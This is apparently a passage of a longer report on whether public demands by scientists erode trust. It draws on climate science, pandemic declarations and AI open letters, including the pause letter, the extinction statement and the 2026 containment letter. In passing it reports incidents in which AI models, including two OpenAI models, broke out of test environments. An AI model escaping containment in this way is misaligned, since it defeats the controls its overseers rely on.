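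This is awkward for signatories, because a demand is more likely to raise doubts about their motives than about their technical skill. AI scientists' average trustworthiness rating is already near the middle of the scale. If a demand lowered it by a hypothetical 0.3 points, it would fall on the distrustful side, whereas climate scientists' rating could drop as much and stay above the middle. However, people who already distrust AI scientists have less trust to lose.

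People who think AI scientists are careless about consequences might think better of a researcher who warns about them. They might equally wonder why someone who helped build the technology is only now complaining. The ratings can't show which reaction is more likely, because they cover AI scientists as a group, from those who sell chatbots to those who want to stop them.

Ratings of AI scientists are less politically divided than ratings of other scientists, which is better news for signatories. In 2025, ideology accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, down from 7% the year before. The figure was 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. Watching Fox News was associated with lower ratings of scientists in general, but had no detectable association with ratings of AI scientists in 2025. Ideology also did not predict support for federal funding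 of AI research, though it did predict support for funding climate science and science in general.

When those surveys took place, people disagreed about AI scientists, but whether someone was liberal or conservative did little to predict their view. An AI researcher could therefore make a demand without half the audience having already taken sides against the field. People would probably have inferred less about a scientist's politics from a warning about AI than from Vraga's warnings about marijuana and climate change.

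It is less clear whether this is still true. The latest of these ratings are from February 2025, before the superintelligence statement, the containment letter and the statement on Anthropic. Pew's figures from October 2025 are more recent, but they cover scientists in general and might not change much if a party split over AI researchers developed.

Surveys from 2024 already showed some signs of wariness on the right. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites one in which Americans on the right were 41 percentage points more likely than those on the left to be hesitant about, or resistant to, four innovations. The four included AI, but also green energy and genetically modified food, which may account for more of the gap. In another survey, people who called themselves extremely conservative were the most likely to have no trust in research by technology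 companies. This distrust might hurt signatories who work for AI companies, but it might also make conservatives more receptive to people who want to restrain those companies, so wariness of AI on the right need not become hostility to the scientists who warn about it.

### What an average can hide

Averages can obscure large differences within an audience, as Bhatti and Wald (2026) show in *There is not one public*. In the winter of 2023–24, 927 people read a news article about either extreme heat or salmonella, then rated the scientists who study that topic. A statistical method sorted people with similar ratings into five groups. These are the groups for the 466 people who read about heat. Ratings and political views are both measured from 1 to 7, with 7 on the political scale meaning extremely conservative.

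| Group | Share of readers | Scientists' competence | Scientists' integrity | Group's politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estranged | 8% | 2.67 | 2.23 | 5.49 |
| Skeptics | 27% | 4.59 | 4.07 | 4.95 |
| Moderates | 27% | 5.44 | 5.13 | 4.26 |
| Optimists | 20% | 6.26 | 5.80 | 3.76 |
| Enthusiasts | 18% | 6.81 | 6.64 | 3.28 |

The overall average for integrity was 4.98, which describes the Moderates fairly well but hardly anybody else. Suppose a scientist's demand lowered that rating by a full point among the Skeptics and raised it by 0.57 points among the Moderates and Optimists. The average would not change, so a researcher who looked only at it would report that the demand was harmless, even though more than a quarter of the audience had lost a good deal of trust.

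A loss confined to the Estranged, the smallest group, would be hard to detect even if no other group's ratings rose. If every Estranged reader lowered their rating by a full point, the overall average would drop by less than 0.08 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Kotcher's experiment was much too small to distinguish that drop from chance. The Skeptics may matter more in practice, because the Estranged already rate scientists so low that their ratings can't fall much further.

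The groups are not fixed types of people. Among those who read about salmonella, the Optimists rated scientists higher than the Enthusiasts did. If the subject were AI, the groups might not follow politics either, since ideology predicted little on that subject in 2025. An experiment on AI demands might therefore miss the people who had lost trust if it broke its results down only by party. Asking participants beforehand how much they trust AI scientists would be a better way to find them.

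### What scientists think of advocacy

The 2021 poll also covered 1,107 researchers who study climate change. They agreed more strongly than the German and American citizens surveyed that scientists should engage publicly and politically, so scientists who hold back can't simply be following public opinion.

The interviews by Messling and colleagues suggest that climate scientists often worry about how their colleagues will react to advocacy. Many of the younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy but feared for their careers, and some were willing to wait until they had a reputation for sound research. One interviewee recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing him and his friends, without naming them, of seeking fame and not knowing what they were talking about. Others worried that an outspoken colleague would damage their own standing too. If AI researchers behave similarly, open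 letters will overrepresent people who are too eminent to be punished, and not signing will be weak evidence of disagreement.

Scientists who reject advocacy and scientists who defend it often both appeal to scientific integrity. Several interviewees thought that taking sides would compromise it, while others thought it required them to speak out when a politician misused their findings. *Between Two Worlds*, an account of research on scientists' attitudes to climate activism, describes the same split between those who see activism as a threat to science and those who see it as a moral extension of their work. Dablander and colleagues take the second view. According to the news article *Why should scientists take the lead in the fight against climate change?*, they want scientists to stop treating such engagement as secondary to their real job, and then to find practical ways to engage, such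 as working with campaign groups or sitting on political panels. That advice will not persuade scientists who have thought about their role and concluded that it does not include advocacy.

AI researchers who call for a ban may face more disagreement from their colleagues than from the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how AI researchers and members of the US public felt about policies on AI systems that could have experiences of their own. On a scale where zero was neutral and negative numbers meant disagreement, researchers averaged −0.91 on whether governments should ban such systems, compared with −0.13 for the public. Researchers also rejected the idea that developers should never build them (−0.70), while the public agreed slightly (0.20). Researchers did support developers putting safeguards in place now (0.79).

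The researchers might answer differently about a ban on AI that might kill everyone, such as superintelligence, than about a ban on AI that has feelings. On average, they agreed only weakly that subjective experience would make a system more dangerous to humanity (0.29), so safety probably gave many of them little reason to want a ban. Their answers also concern which policies they prefer, not whether they think scientists should campaign for policies. A researcher could favour a ban and still think that scientists should leave the campaigning to others.

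## The record in climate science and public health

Climate scientists and public health experts have been advising governments for much longer than AI researchers have. Researchers can study what happened in the years after these scientists made demands, which they can't do in an experiment with the fictional Dr Wilson. But they have no comparison group, because they can't observe the same pandemic without the open letters.

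### A panel that may not prescribe

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, works under roughly the rule that critics of advocacy would like AI researchers to follow. Its authors assess published research on warming, its effects and possible responses. Under principles the IPCC (1998) adopted, their reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts relevant to particular policies. The IPCC (2010) later described its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Authors may therefore estimate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2 degrees, but they may not say that governments ought to make the cuts.

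The panel was less careful at first. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes how one of the groups behind its first report, in 1990, debated policy alternatives. Several developing countries were unhappy with this, because most participants came from richer countries and the panel seemed likely to become the main place where climate policy was worked out. A separate committee took over drafting a climate treaty, and the panel increasingly presented itself as a scientific body, so its neutrality was partly a political settlement between governments.

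Governments also have to endorse the reports. Under the IPCC's (2024) procedure, delegates meet the authors and go through each Summary for Policymakers line by line until the governments agree on the wording. The authors attend to make sure that every change fits the underlying report. Governments then accept the full report without debating it line by line, and afterwards authors may make only minor corrections or changes that keep it consistent with the summary. If governments cannot reach consensus, the panel's principles require it to explain the differing views and, on request, to record them.

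Approving a finding in this way makes it awkward for a government to dispute it later, but the procedure also lets every government bargain over the text. During the approval of the 2023 summary, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was removed, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. It was removed even though it complied with the rule against prescribing policy, since it described a cause and recommended nothing.

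Reviewers have also disagreed about what counts as prescribing. For the panel's 2001 assessment, some authors drew a diagram, nicknamed the "burning embers", whose colours showed how various harms would grow as temperatures rose. They wanted to help governments judge when warming became "dangerous", the word used in the climate treaty. A US government reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence to make that judgement came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram showed the danger beginning too late. When delegates discussed a new version in 2014, Britain proposed removing its dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral". Mahony concludes that the panel will have to keep renegotiating the boundary as circumstances change.

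Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy, citing different evidence over the years. Pielke (2004), in *Bring the Policy Back In*, objected that the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had written the foreword to a report in which campaign groups called for measures including a 2-degree limit on warming. Pielke (2008), in *The IPCC, Scientific Advice and Advocacy*, objected to Pachauri telling reporters that rich countries should "get off the back of India and China". Both were cases of open advocacy by an official who was supposed to be neutral. In 2004, Pielke wanted the panel to go back to assessing a wide range of policy options, because avoiding them left it more exposed to charges of bias.

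The reports themselves are a better test of the charge. In *The Political Agenda of the IPCC*, Pielke argues that the panel's sixth assessment adopted "transformational change" as a political goal, covering everything from people's inner lives to their desire for economic growth. The passages he quotes support him only in part. The authors wrote that paths without growth "may be crucial" to combining lower emissions with social goals, and they cited studies, which is close to the hedged style that Betz recommends. In its announcement, the panel said that "the right action now" could bring a change "essential for a sustainable, equitable world". This is harder to defend, because climate models cannot show that the world ought to be equitable.

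Pielke concedes that many hundreds of people write the reports, largely independently, and that a reader could find a different political story in their nearly 10,000 pages. That weakens the case for a concealed plan, but stealth advocacy does not need one. Even a list of options can push policy in one direction. Many scenarios in the panel's fifth assessment relied on growing plants, burning them for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide. The panel did not recommend this unproven technology, but Mahony notes that it has since become a serious option in national plans.

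Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the panel's technical summaries, its summaries for policymakers and ten newspapers. They found that the summaries for policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the technical evidence and newspapers leaned further, but both stayed within the ranges that the panel's scientists accepted. Almost none of the shift came from choosing worst-case scenarios. This does not answer Pielke's complaint that the underlying reports rely too heavily on such scenarios, because the comparison used the technical summaries as its baseline.

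It is unclear how much advocacy has reduced trust in the panel. *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, found that the panel's spokespeople had not always kept to the rule and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". The review also describes another likely source of harm. The panel had made an error about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, and its official response came more than a month after the error was widely known and did not say whether the panel had been wrong. People who trusted the panel less in 2010 could have been reacting to the mistake, the slow reply or the chairman's politics.

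The panel has also been attacked despite its neutrality. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* reports that when climate researchers revised one extreme scenario in 2026, President Trump announced that the panel had admitted its projections were wrong. The neutrality rule does not stop authors from campaigning in their own time. *Actions speak louder than words* cites a survey in which a quarter of the panel's authors had attended demonstrations. The Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes* argues that the reports should not recommend policies, but that the scientists who write them should feel free to do so.

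### James Hansen

James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies for more than 30 years, gave his best-known warning in June 1988. He told a US Senate committee that the world was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he was 99% sure the warming was not a natural fluctuation, and that the greenhouse effect was already making heatwaves more likely. He did not demand any particular policy on emissions.

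Even so, Hansen annoyed many of his colleagues, who also expected warming but thought he had claimed to detect its cause too early and too confidently. In 1989 *Science* covered the quarrel under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". His colleagues were objecting to a descriptive claim. The IPCC said in its first report that unequivocal detection would probably take at least another decade, but by 1995 it found that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Hansen's reputation could recover because temperature measurements continued to show warming.

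He made most of his policy demands later. From about 2007 he called for a halt to new coal plants that did not capture their carbon dioxide, and he came to favour a rising carbon tax whose proceeds would go to the public. Police arrested him at several protests, including some against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. In 2013 he left NASA to spend more time on campaigning and on lawsuits against the government.

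In *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Alvarez quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann defending Hansen's calls for a carbon tax. Mann saw nothing wrong with scientists using their knowledge to speak about the "implications of our research". But climate research does not imply a carbon tax. Many environmental groups accepted the same climate science and in 2009 supported the main alternative, a system of tradable permits, which Hansen opposed. Choosing between the two policies took economics and political judgement.

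Congress adopted neither measure. President Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, but thousands of other people had also protested against it, and oil prices had fallen. The effect of advocacy on Hansen's credibility is just as hard to judge, because pollsters usually asked about climate change and not about him. Emily Garner, a pollster at a progressive firm, says in Issues in Science and Technology's *Who’s Afraid to Share Science in Their Listserv?* that Republicans began to drift away on the issue around 2008, when scientists became associated with policies that Democrats wanted. Hansen's campaign fits that date, but so do Al Gore's film about climate change, a presidential election and a deep recession.

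Republicans and Democrats moved apart on climate change even though some scientists refrained from advocating policies. Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the IPCC's 2007 report on the science, declined to say what governments should do about its findings, calling that "a societal choice".

### The quarrel over neutrality in 2024

In a 2024 commentary, the Cambridge University geographer Ulf Büntgen urged colleagues to keep climate science separate from climate activism, and wrote that scholars "should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies". According to Varsity, a student newspaper, he did not object to scholars taking public positions. He feared that activism would lead them to select convenient evidence or blame too much on human-caused warming.

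Christel van Eck, Lydia Messling and Katharine Hayhoe replied in the same journal that neutrality was a myth. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt agreed with them in *Science is not value free* (2024). He summarises their advice as saying that scientists should be open about their values and their reasons for advocacy. He thinks it is absurd to ask scientists to be indifferent, since a doctor working on a vaccine naturally hopes that it will work. He also thinks it is safer for scientists to admit their values than to hide them, because a critic who uncovers hidden values can use them to dismiss the research.

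Schmidt's vaccine example also supports Büntgen's argument. Doctors hope for good results, so trials often conceal from them which patients received the vaccine. Climate scientists likewise need methods that keep their hopes from affecting their results, whether or not they go on marches. Openness about values may be riskier than Schmidt supposes, since in Elliott's experiments a scientist who disclosed his values never gained trust by it and often lost some.

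The physicist Tim Palmer raised a different objection in a comment below Schmidt's article. He agreed that scientists should be open about their value judgements but disagreed that value-free science was undesirable. In his view, "to reduce the risk of extreme weather, we must cut emissions" is a factual statement about means and ends, whereas "we must cut emissions" is not. He added that some climate modellers tend to hide their models' biases, perhaps because they fear weakening the political effect of their work. If he is right, this is the harm that Büntgen described, and modellers could cause it without joining a protest.

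Another reply, *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025), criticizes Büntgen for not defining "science" or "activism". Definitions would help, but so would a study comparing published work by climate scientists who campaign with work by those who do not, to see whose results hold up better.

### The March for Science

In April 2017, three months after Donald Trump first became president, scientists and their supporters marched in cities across the United States. The organisers called the March for Science nonpartisan and asked for research funding and evidence-based policies. For *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, Motta (2018) surveyed the same people online three days before and two days after the march. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists became more positive and conservatives' more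 negative. Attitudes towards scientific research hardly changed, so people may have changed their opinion of scientists without doubting the findings.

This is some of the best evidence that real collective action by scientists can divide the public, but it covers only a few days and, according to Motta's later article in Scientific American, only 350 people. Nobody could keep a comparison group from hearing about the march, so other political news that week may have contributed to the change. The change may also have faded within a month.

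Dablander's protest experiment found no such loss, but that need not contradict this, because many readers in the experiment barely noticed the scientist, whereas scientists were the focus of the 2017 march. A letter with hundreds of famous signatories is probably more like the march, and calling the letter nonpartisan may not help much.

### Health experts and the protests of June 2020

In the spring of 2020, US health officials were telling people to avoid crowds. Then a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and huge crowds protested. More than 1,200 health professionals signed an open letter supporting the protests. They said racism was a deadly public health problem and had made the pandemic worse for Black Americans. They asked officials not to break up the protests in the name of health, and recommended masks and distancing for those who took part. They said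 their support did not extend to all gatherings, and specifically excluded protests against stay-at-home orders.

The signatories did not deny that the virus could spread at a protest as it could in any other crowd, but they argued that protesting against racism was worth the risk. Because they stated this judgement openly, they count as issue advocates in Pielke's scheme, not stealth advocates. However, the letter cast doubt on officials' earlier advice to stay away from funerals, which had often been given as though the scientific evidence alone required it. If a good enough cause could outweigh the risk of infection, a grieving family might think that a funeral could too.

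The protests do not seem to have caused the feared surge in cases. The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues found no sign that they sped up the spread of the virus, partly because other residents stayed home more. The effect on trust is much less clear, since no survey like Motta's seems to have questioned the same people just before and after the letter. Someone who lost faith in health experts that summer could also have been angry about closed schools or changing advice on masks.

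### Two declarations in October 2020

Four months later, two groups of experts published opposite demands within about ten days of each other. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote the Great Barrington Declaration. They said lockdowns were doing serious damage, for instance by reducing cancer screening and childhood vaccination. They also said the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of the disease as the young. They called for "focused protection", in which people at low risk would return to normal life and build immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable.

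The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet*, called this "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". Its signatories said that nobody had shown that infection gave lasting immunity, and that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions. They wanted governments to suppress the virus, with restrictions where necessary, until vaccines arrived.

The two groups agreed on more than their supporters usually admitted. Both knew that the disease was far more dangerous to the old and that lockdowns did harm. They disagreed about some facts, such as whether a country could shield its vulnerable people while the virus spread among everyone else. They also faced the question of how much schooling children should lose to protect their grandparents, which depends on values.

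Neither text separated disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. The declaration described its plan as the "most compassionate" one. The memorandum said that isolating large groups for a long time was "practically impossible and highly unethical", but a study of care homes could test only whether it was practically impossible. The memorandum's title claimed a "scientific consensus" just after three prominent scientists had publicly dissented. The declaration's long list of signatures was no better evidence of scientific agreement, because anyone could sign online and journalists soon found invented doctors on the list.

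Successful vaccine trials in November strengthened the case for controlling the virus until vaccines arrived. But neither statement had much influence on what governments did. Florida had lifted most of its restrictions in September, before the declaration came out, and England's second lockdown followed weeks of warnings from the government's own advisers.

Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, privately dismissed the declaration as the work of "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. When his email became public in 2021, the declaration's supporters took it as proof that the scientific establishment was suppressing dissent. In 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job. The declaration had lowered his standing among many of his colleagues but earned him the trust of the politicians who appointed him.

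People who wanted to follow scientific advice in October 2020 could choose between two statements, each backed by professors from famous universities. A humbler tone might not have helped them, since it made little difference to trust in the scientist in the German experiment on school closures.

### Why timing does not settle the matter

Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did until about the turn of the century. They fell behind around 2008, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and between 2018 and 2021 their trust dropped by 10 percentage points while Democrats' rose by 11. Scientists' advocacy became more visible over the same years, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the change.

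However, a gap in trust can open between parties without anyone changing their mind about science. Suppose each party has 100 voters, of whom 80 trust scientists. If ten distrustful Democrats become Republicans and ten trusting Republicans become Democrats, trust falls to 70% among Republicans and rises to 90% among Democrats. Something like this has been happening in the United States, where people without degrees, who trust scientists less, have been moving towards the Republicans and graduates towards the Democrats.

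Sorting of this kind can't explain all of the change in confidence. In the example, 160 of the 200 voters trust scientists both before and after, but Americans' overall confidence in scientists fell by 11 points between 2020 and 2024. Too few people change parties in 20 months to produce the steep drop in Republicans' confidence between April 2020 and December 2021, so many Republicans must have lost confidence during the pandemic.

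The public statements of 2020 are unlikely to be the whole cause of the fall in Americans' confidence in scientists. Pew Research Center found that 39% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in scientists in April 2020 and again in November, after the June letter, both October declarations and *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden. By December 2021 the figure was 29%. Most of the overall fall therefore came in a year of vaccine mandates and new variants. However, gains among Democrats may have hidden earlier losses among Republicans, and some damage from the statements may have been slow to appear.

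Garner thinks the main mistake was using scientists as messengers for policies that had become partisan. She says putting a leading scientist on television to validate a policy polarised people and "didn't really convince anybody". Her colleague Celinda Lake adds that changes in scientific advice unnerve people, even though they want scientists to correct themselves. If Garner is right, politicians can make a scientist look partisan without the scientist signing anything. But this is a pollster's interpretation, and the polls cannot separate the effect of what scientists said from the effect of how politicians used it.

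As a rough comparison, scientists in many other countries also recommended restrictions, yet Cologna's 68-country survey found no clear link between people's politics and their trust in scientists in most places. Advocacy may therefore damage trust most where political parties already disagree about the policy.

### How AI differs

AI researchers today are in some ways closer to Hansen in June 1988 than to the climate scientists who marched in 2017. The IPCC did not exist when Hansen testified, and AI has no assessment body with a history like the IPCC's, although the International AI Safety Report is a recent attempt at something similar. Many IPCC authors leave neutral assessment to the institution and campaign separately, but AI researchers who want to do the same have no long-trusted institution. Listeners who doubt a signatory also have no equally established source to check the claim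 against.

AI experts also agree much less about the size of the danger. By 2017 nearly all climate scientists accepted that people were warming the planet, so those who marched could cite a shared finding. Calls to prohibit superintelligence are more like the declarations of October 2020, because other qualified people openly reject the assessment behind them. Evidence also may not settle the dispute as it did for Hansen, because a few more years without a catastrophe would not show which side is right about extinction.

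The InterAcademy Council's review advised the IPCC to distinguish strong opinions, which a committee can balance by including people who disagree, from financial interests, which it should exclude where possible. That would be difficult for AI, because many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that sell them, and some own shares. An assessment panel would miss much of what is known if it excluded them, but if they dominated it, the public would have as much reason to doubt its conclusions as those of a climate panel run by oil companies. A workable compromise would be for company researchers to give evidence in public and for people with no stake in the companies to write the conclusions.

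## What has happened to signatories and expert bodies in AI

Researchers have signed public statements about AI since March 2023, and critics have attacked the statements from the start. These attacks don't show that trust has fallen, because the critics may never have trusted the signatories and the public may never have heard of the critics. Measuring a loss of trust would require surveying the same people before and after a statement, as Motta did around the March for Science. Nobody seems to have done that for AI. Surveys have found that Americans rate AI scientists below other scientists, but the ratings don't distinguish signatories from other AI scientists.

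### Objections to the extinction statement

Critics attacked the science of the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, the motives behind it and its neglect of the harm that AI already does, even though it contained no policy. This suggests that signing a risk statement may not be much safer than signing a demand, such as the pause letter of two months earlier.

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark that the risk was low, and saw "no obvious path" from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intention or get past every attempt to contain it. The escapes of 2026 make that confidence look premature, although the models got out of badly secured test environments, which is far short of defeating every safeguard. *Existential Risk?*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also called for a conversation about more realistic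 risks, but its writer said that the signatories included AI scientists "who I really respect".

Critics who questioned the signatories' motives started with the most prominent names. TIME reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, whose work the pause letter had cited, comparing the industry to a villain in *Scooby-Doo* who shouts about a monster to distract people from his own misdeeds. It also reports a wider view that industry leaders had a "credibility problem". Calo added that doomsaying makes a product look powerful, and that worrying about a hypothetical danger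 costs a company less than correcting the bias in its present systems.

These critics accused the companies of using the scientists' integrity, in the sense of Hendriks's questionnaire, but mostly did not question it. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely afraid. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement a bluff but told PopSci that most of the people behind it meant well.

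LeCun disagrees with Calo about how the warnings affect sales. He told Forlini (2026), in the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that executives who talk about AI killing everyone are running the "worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The disagreement matters because a warning that goes against the speaker's interests should be more persuasive than one that serves them. The executives' signatures therefore made the extinction statement more credible if LeCun is right about sales, even though he thinks the statement is wrong, and less credible if Calo is right. Neither offers figures on whether frightening statements attract customers or put them off.

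Calo's other main complaint was that money and attention are limited, so a speculative danger diverts them from harm that is already happening. He noted that the signatories had practically admitted this by using the word "priority". An editorial in *Nature*, republished by the AI Now Institute, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Vice reported similar objections from other researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that attending only to present harms would be reckless, and so would ignoring them. His reply addresses the objection that the statement dismissed present harms, but not Calo's point that money and attention are limited.

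Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement proposed no remedy, but DAIR responded to it on the day it appeared by reposting its reply to the letter. Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, had likewise criticized the pause letter for distracting from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The pause letter also drew criticism of the pause itself. According to Fortune (2023), BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

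Leaving a remedy out of the extinction statement may even have encouraged critics to attack the signatories' motives. Executives were unlikely to sign a demand to halt their own largest experiments, but Meyer (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the extinction statement. Hendrycks wanted this broad support, and told the New York Times, in remarks that CJR quotes, that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". The broad approach brought in executives, whose signatures became the critics' best evidence that the warning was advertising. Including a demand does not always prevent doubts about motives, though, since Elon Musk signed the pause letter and then launched his own AI company.

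Because the statement named no remedy, critics could also supply their own. Calo guessed that "mitigating" the risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to friendly computer science laboratories. A signatory who wanted strict licensing could not cite anything in the 22-word statement to refute him.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Critics usually assume that signatories believe what they sign. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) checked whether this was true of the pause letter in *Why They're Worried*. As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they sent 143 emails to early signatories, including nearly all those connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

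Hardly any of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not think it was the right step. Most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

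The letter's signatories signed mainly to get attention. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, because none of them could easily slow down alone. The roboticist Alan Winfield expected a thousand signatures to achieve nothing by themselves, but hoped they would prompt regulators to act. The signatories all wanted some regulation but differed widely over how much. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work, while James Koppel thought nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

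Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. Even if all 37 contributors had opposed the pause, the other 106 people the students wrote to, 74% of the total, could all have supported it. The study proves that people can sign a letter without agreeing with it, but it can't show how often signatories do so.

The roboticist Benjamin Rosman defended signing a text one only partly accepts. "Obviously you don't agree with everything", he said, and on average the letter matched his views. That is a reasonable way to treat a petition, and politicians vote for imperfect bills for the same reason. But readers of the pause letter were also invited to accept its claims on the signatories' authority, which a legislator's vote does not involve. Trust in a scientist's claim is warranted only if the scientist believes it. Vardi did not believe most of the letter, so his signature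 did not justify trusting those parts, and this would be true even if the letter had contained only descriptive sentences.

Scientists who sign a call for a pause in order to get something else, such as new regulation, mislead the public about what experts want, unlike open advocates, who want the pause they call for. Critics of advocacy usually describe a different danger. Journalists can expose the mismatch with a single phone call. Short statements reduce the problem because they contain less to disagree with, and organisers of long ones could print each signatory's reservations beside the name.

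Later letters may have the same weakness. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, employees of AI companies signed a letter that raised the possibility of slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with outside support, in case it becomes necessary.

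### LeCun and the containment letter

A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, both signed the October 2026 letter about containing AI models. Reuters reports that LeCun did not sign, and that he has attributed the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than existential risk. Reuters does not quote him giving a reason for not signing, so its report does not establish that his view of the incidents was the reason.

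His interview with Forlini, published twelve days before the letter, makes the connection less obvious. In it, LeCun said the escapes were "totally preventable" and blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". One might expect someone with that view to welcome the letter's call to disconnect dangerous models from the internet.

He may have objected to other parts of the letter, such as its calls for more research on AI safety and for an international body. LeCun told Forlini that people who work on safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI. He may also think that good engineers don't need an international body to tell them to fix a leak. These are guesses, but the interview does show that LeCun's distrust of people in AI safety extends well beyond signed demands. He said that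 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much closer to effective altruism than Amodei admits, and called him "completely deluded". LeCun also runs a new AI company, so anyone who discounts the executives' warnings because of their commercial interests should treat his reassurances the same way.

### Bengio as chair and as signatory

Yoshua Bengio is the best test of whether a scientist can make demands and still lead a neutral assessment. He signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the call to prohibit superintelligence and the containment letter. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and by July 2026 he was co-chair of a United Nations (UN) scientific panel on AI.

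The second full edition of the safety report appeared in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". It describes possible safeguards, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, and the limits of each. Some sentences lean towards action, such as the statement that risks "must be effectively managed" if people are to get the full benefit of AI. This is a claim about means and ends, much like Palmer's sentence about cutting emissions to reduce extreme weather, and few opponents of regulation would dispute it.

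They also handle inductive risk carefully. They describe an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. They don't decide which mistake is worse. The UN panel's press release was less balanced. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments may get conclusive evidence only after they have lost the chance to use it. Xinhua's account includes no matching warning about acting too soon.

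The safety report describes rival views where experts disagree. On jobs, for example, it notes that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large losses of employment and wages. The 2024 interim report set out experts' differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks in a similar way, according to Computer Weekly. Reviewers comment on the drafts, and the writers incorporate the comments "where appropriate". The report's description of this process mentions neither a vote nor separate statements by dissenters. The UN panel's members affirm broad agreement with their findings, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) adds that no member need endorse every point. Both methods let people who disagree work together, but a reader can't find out who disagreed with what.

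The choice of contributors offers more protection. Hinton was a senior adviser to the safety report, and so was Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reviewed drafts, but none of the listed writers gives an affiliation with these companies. This is close to the right arrangement for a field in which so many experts have a financial stake.

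The report's content is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that Bengio uses it to campaign. Eight months before the containment letter, the report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. The later escapes don't contradict this conclusion, because it concerned systems that nobody has a clear way of bringing back under control. A chair who wanted to frighten governments into a prohibition would have had reason to leave it out. The conclusion may be more persuasive in a report Bengio led than it would be coming from a technology company.

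Bengio tries to separate his roles when he speaks. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he discussed the report's findings as its chair and then, speaking as a researcher, said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement. The interviewer recorded each change of role. A television audience would probably miss these changes, and even a careful reader has to keep track of when Bengio moves from neutral reporting to his own opinion. Readers have to make a similar effort with the report's disclaimer, which states that the text need not represent the chair's views but that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

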